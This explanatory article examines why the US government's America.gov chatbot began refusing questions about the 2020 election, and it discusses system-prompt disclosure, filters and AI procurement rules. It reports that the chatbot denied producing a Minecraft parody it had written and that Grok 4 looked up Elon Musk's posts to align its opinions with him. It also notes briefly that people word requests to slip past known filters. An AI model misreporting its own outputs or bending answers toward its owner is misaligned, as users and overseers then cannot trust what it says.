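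The White House neither confirmed nor denied a change. According to Raw Story's *White House says new AI chatbot will be 'updated'* (2026), an unnamed official told Dale on Tuesday that the site would "continue to be updated" and that "the President and Administration have been clear about issues surrounding the 2020 election". In a statement to Axios on Wednesday, the White House again promised updates to provide "the most accurate and reliable federal information and resources". The GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about the chatbot's guardrails.

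### Chance, two models, stored answers or politics

David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the US government's personnel office, gave Lotz harmless explanations. The model might have had an instruction to avoid politics from the start. A factual question about an election could also be a borderline case of what the model treats as political, so chance would decide whether it answered.

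Chance alone doesn't explain the pattern well. If the chatbot refused each such question half the time, the probability that it would answer four of them and later refuse the same four would be (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%. Dale reported that "numerous" topics had switched from answers to refusals overnight. Reporters were looking for changes, so a striking run was more likely to be published, but so many switches together suggest a common cause.

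The second explanation, which is quite plausible, is that Gemini and Grok handle such questions differently. In 2024 Google made Gemini withhold all election results. In *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable*, the Brookings Institution gave political quizzes to seven chatbots, and Gemini was one of two that repeatedly refused. Those quizzes were designed to place people on a partisan scale, though, which is different from asking who won an election. If the software moved traffic from one model to the other, its behaviour on many topics could change at once without anyone editing an instruction.

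Nesting's third explanation is stored answers, which America.gov may reuse for up to two hours. Reuse can't cause the first refusal, but it can make a chance refusal look like a policy, because everyone who asks the same question in that time may get the same reply.

Another possibility, which Lotz's experts did not raise, is a gradual rollout or rollback, in which some users get the new version while others still have the old one. From outside, this would look much like what happened on Wednesday morning.

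The suspicion of political tuning rests mainly on timing. The refusals began within hours of embarrassing answers, at an event where the president was speaking. Dale wrote that the administration "appears to have changed" the chatbot. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Lotz that chance could explain the results, but that the guardrails might also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants. But the answers came back twice within two days, which is odd if someone wanted them gone. Officials may have reversed an edit because of the bad publicity, or there may have been no edit. Fortune's headline on the Associated Press report said that the White House had made the chatbot stop, but Weissert (2026), in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020*, gives no evidence of who or what caused the change.

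Asking the chatbot didn't help, because it told Lotz that it could not share its internal instructions, and its statements about itself were unreliable anyway. When users typed "play Minecraft", it produced a long parody of the poem that ends that video game. *Trump's New America.gov Chatbot Seems to Drop Acid* (Pearl, 2026) reports that everyone Pearl asked to try it got the same text word for word, which suggests that the developers had written a fixed reply. *The US government's new AI chatbot gives Minecraft's end poem a bureaucratic twist* (Dent, 2026) reports that the chatbot then denied having produced the parody. The political refusals, by contrast, came in several wordings. That looks more like a model following an instruction than a filter showing one fixed message, but it doesn't show when anyone wrote the instruction.

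As of early December 2026, neither the White House nor the GSA appears to have explained the refusals. The site is due to become more important, because from early 2027 people should be able to use it for applications and renewals, including enrolling in Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026) reported that the government's personnel office also plans to connect its own new chatbot, which answers questions about that data, to the site.

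### What disclosure would settle

The GSA could probably resolve most of this from its own records. Each explanation would leave a different trace.

| Explanation | Record that would test it |
|---|---|
| Chance | Many replies from one version to the same question, with storage switched off |
| Two models | Which model wrote each reply |
| Stored answers | When the model wrote each reply |
| Partial rollout or rollback | Which version of the assistant produced each reply |
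| New instruction or filter | Dated copies of the system prompt and the filter rules |

If the records showed that someone added a line about election results at 11:30 on Tuesday morning, we would know the change was deliberate, but not why it was made. The person might have wanted to protect the president, or just to keep a service for passports and campsites out of political arguments. The line's wording would help us judge the motive, since "do not discuss campaigns" and "do not say who won in 2020" have different effects on true answers.

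A provider could also show a version number and a time under each reply. Two users who got different answers could then see whether they had used the same version.

### What published prompts leave out

Some providers already publish part of this record. Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude apps since August 2024, with dates, and xAI has published Grok's since the "white genocide" incident of May 2025. OpenAI publishes a long document on how its models should behave, but not the full system prompt that ChatGPT receives. At least one US federal office, the SBA's Office of Advocacy, also publishes prompts. Its *From the Desk of the Chief Counsel* presents a set its staff use to analyse text, and encourages other agencies to adapt them.

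A published prompt lets outsiders find a bad instruction and link a change in behaviour to a date. But the published text may be incomplete. In 2025 Willison pointed out that Anthropic's published prompt left out the instructions for tools such as web search. He found those instructions in a leaked copy. Outsiders also have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use.

Even a complete system prompt doesn't show filters, the choice between models, the ranking of sources, or what retraining has changed. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before giving an opinion on a controversial subject. Willison found no instruction to do this in its system prompt. xAI later explained that when asked for its opinion, the model had looked for what the company or Musk had said to align itself with them.

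### What the rules require

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into the output unless users ask for them or can readily see them. A supplier can meet the visibility requirement by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications or test results, and officials must avoid demanding its weights where practicable.

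The White House budget office issued the guidance on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Contracts have to make compliance a condition of payment or continued use. Suppliers must provide at least an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including details of later training, system prompts and filters. Neither the order nor the guidance appears to have been withdrawn.

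These rules don't fit America.gov well. In a personal blog post, *America.gov Knew Biden Won. Then It Stopped Answering*, robcruise (2026) argues that the refusals conflict with the administration's demand for truthful AI. But a refusal isn't a false statement, and the order doesn't clearly require a model to answer every factual question. The rules also work through contracts, in which a supplier gives information to the buying agency. If the agency itself adds an instruction to avoid election results, it already has all the information, and the order doesn't entitle the public to see it.

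China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers unlawful content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. An earlier draft gave providers three months to prevent the content from recurring, but the final version dropped that deadline, perhaps because nobody can guarantee that retraining will work.

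The Chinese duty concerns unlawful answers, which need not be false. The measures separately require providers to improve accuracy, but they also forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. A correct answer about the Tiananmen Square protests could therefore trigger the duty to retrain, as the censorship in the Qwen models illustrates. European data protection law comes closer to a duty to correct falsehoods, but it covers only personal data, and regulators have not yet decided whether blocking an answer is enough.

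### Reasons to keep some of it secret

Providers have good reasons not to publish everything. A person who knows what a filter looks for can word a request to avoid it, which is a serious problem for Anthropic's weapons filters. Published test questions end up in the training data of later models, so a high score may only reflect memory. Competitors can copy a prompt that took months to refine. A provider that expects criticism of every line of a published prompt may also move a controversial instruction into the weights, where it is much harder to find.

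The argument about evasion is weak for instructions that affect factual answers. A user who learns that an assistant must not name the winner of an election gains no dangerous ability. System prompts also tend to leak, so secrecy mostly delays their discovery. For two of the three bad Grok prompts of 2025, outsiders could quote the instructions back to xAI because the company had published them or left them readable.

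For the parts that do need secrecy, a provider could give an independent auditor access and publish only a hash of each version. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single character of the file produces a different code. In a later dispute, the auditor could calculate the hash of the prompt or filter rules that the provider handed over and compare it with the published one. A match would show that nobody had altered the file since the hash was published, but the auditor would still need the server logs to confirm that the assistant had been using that file.
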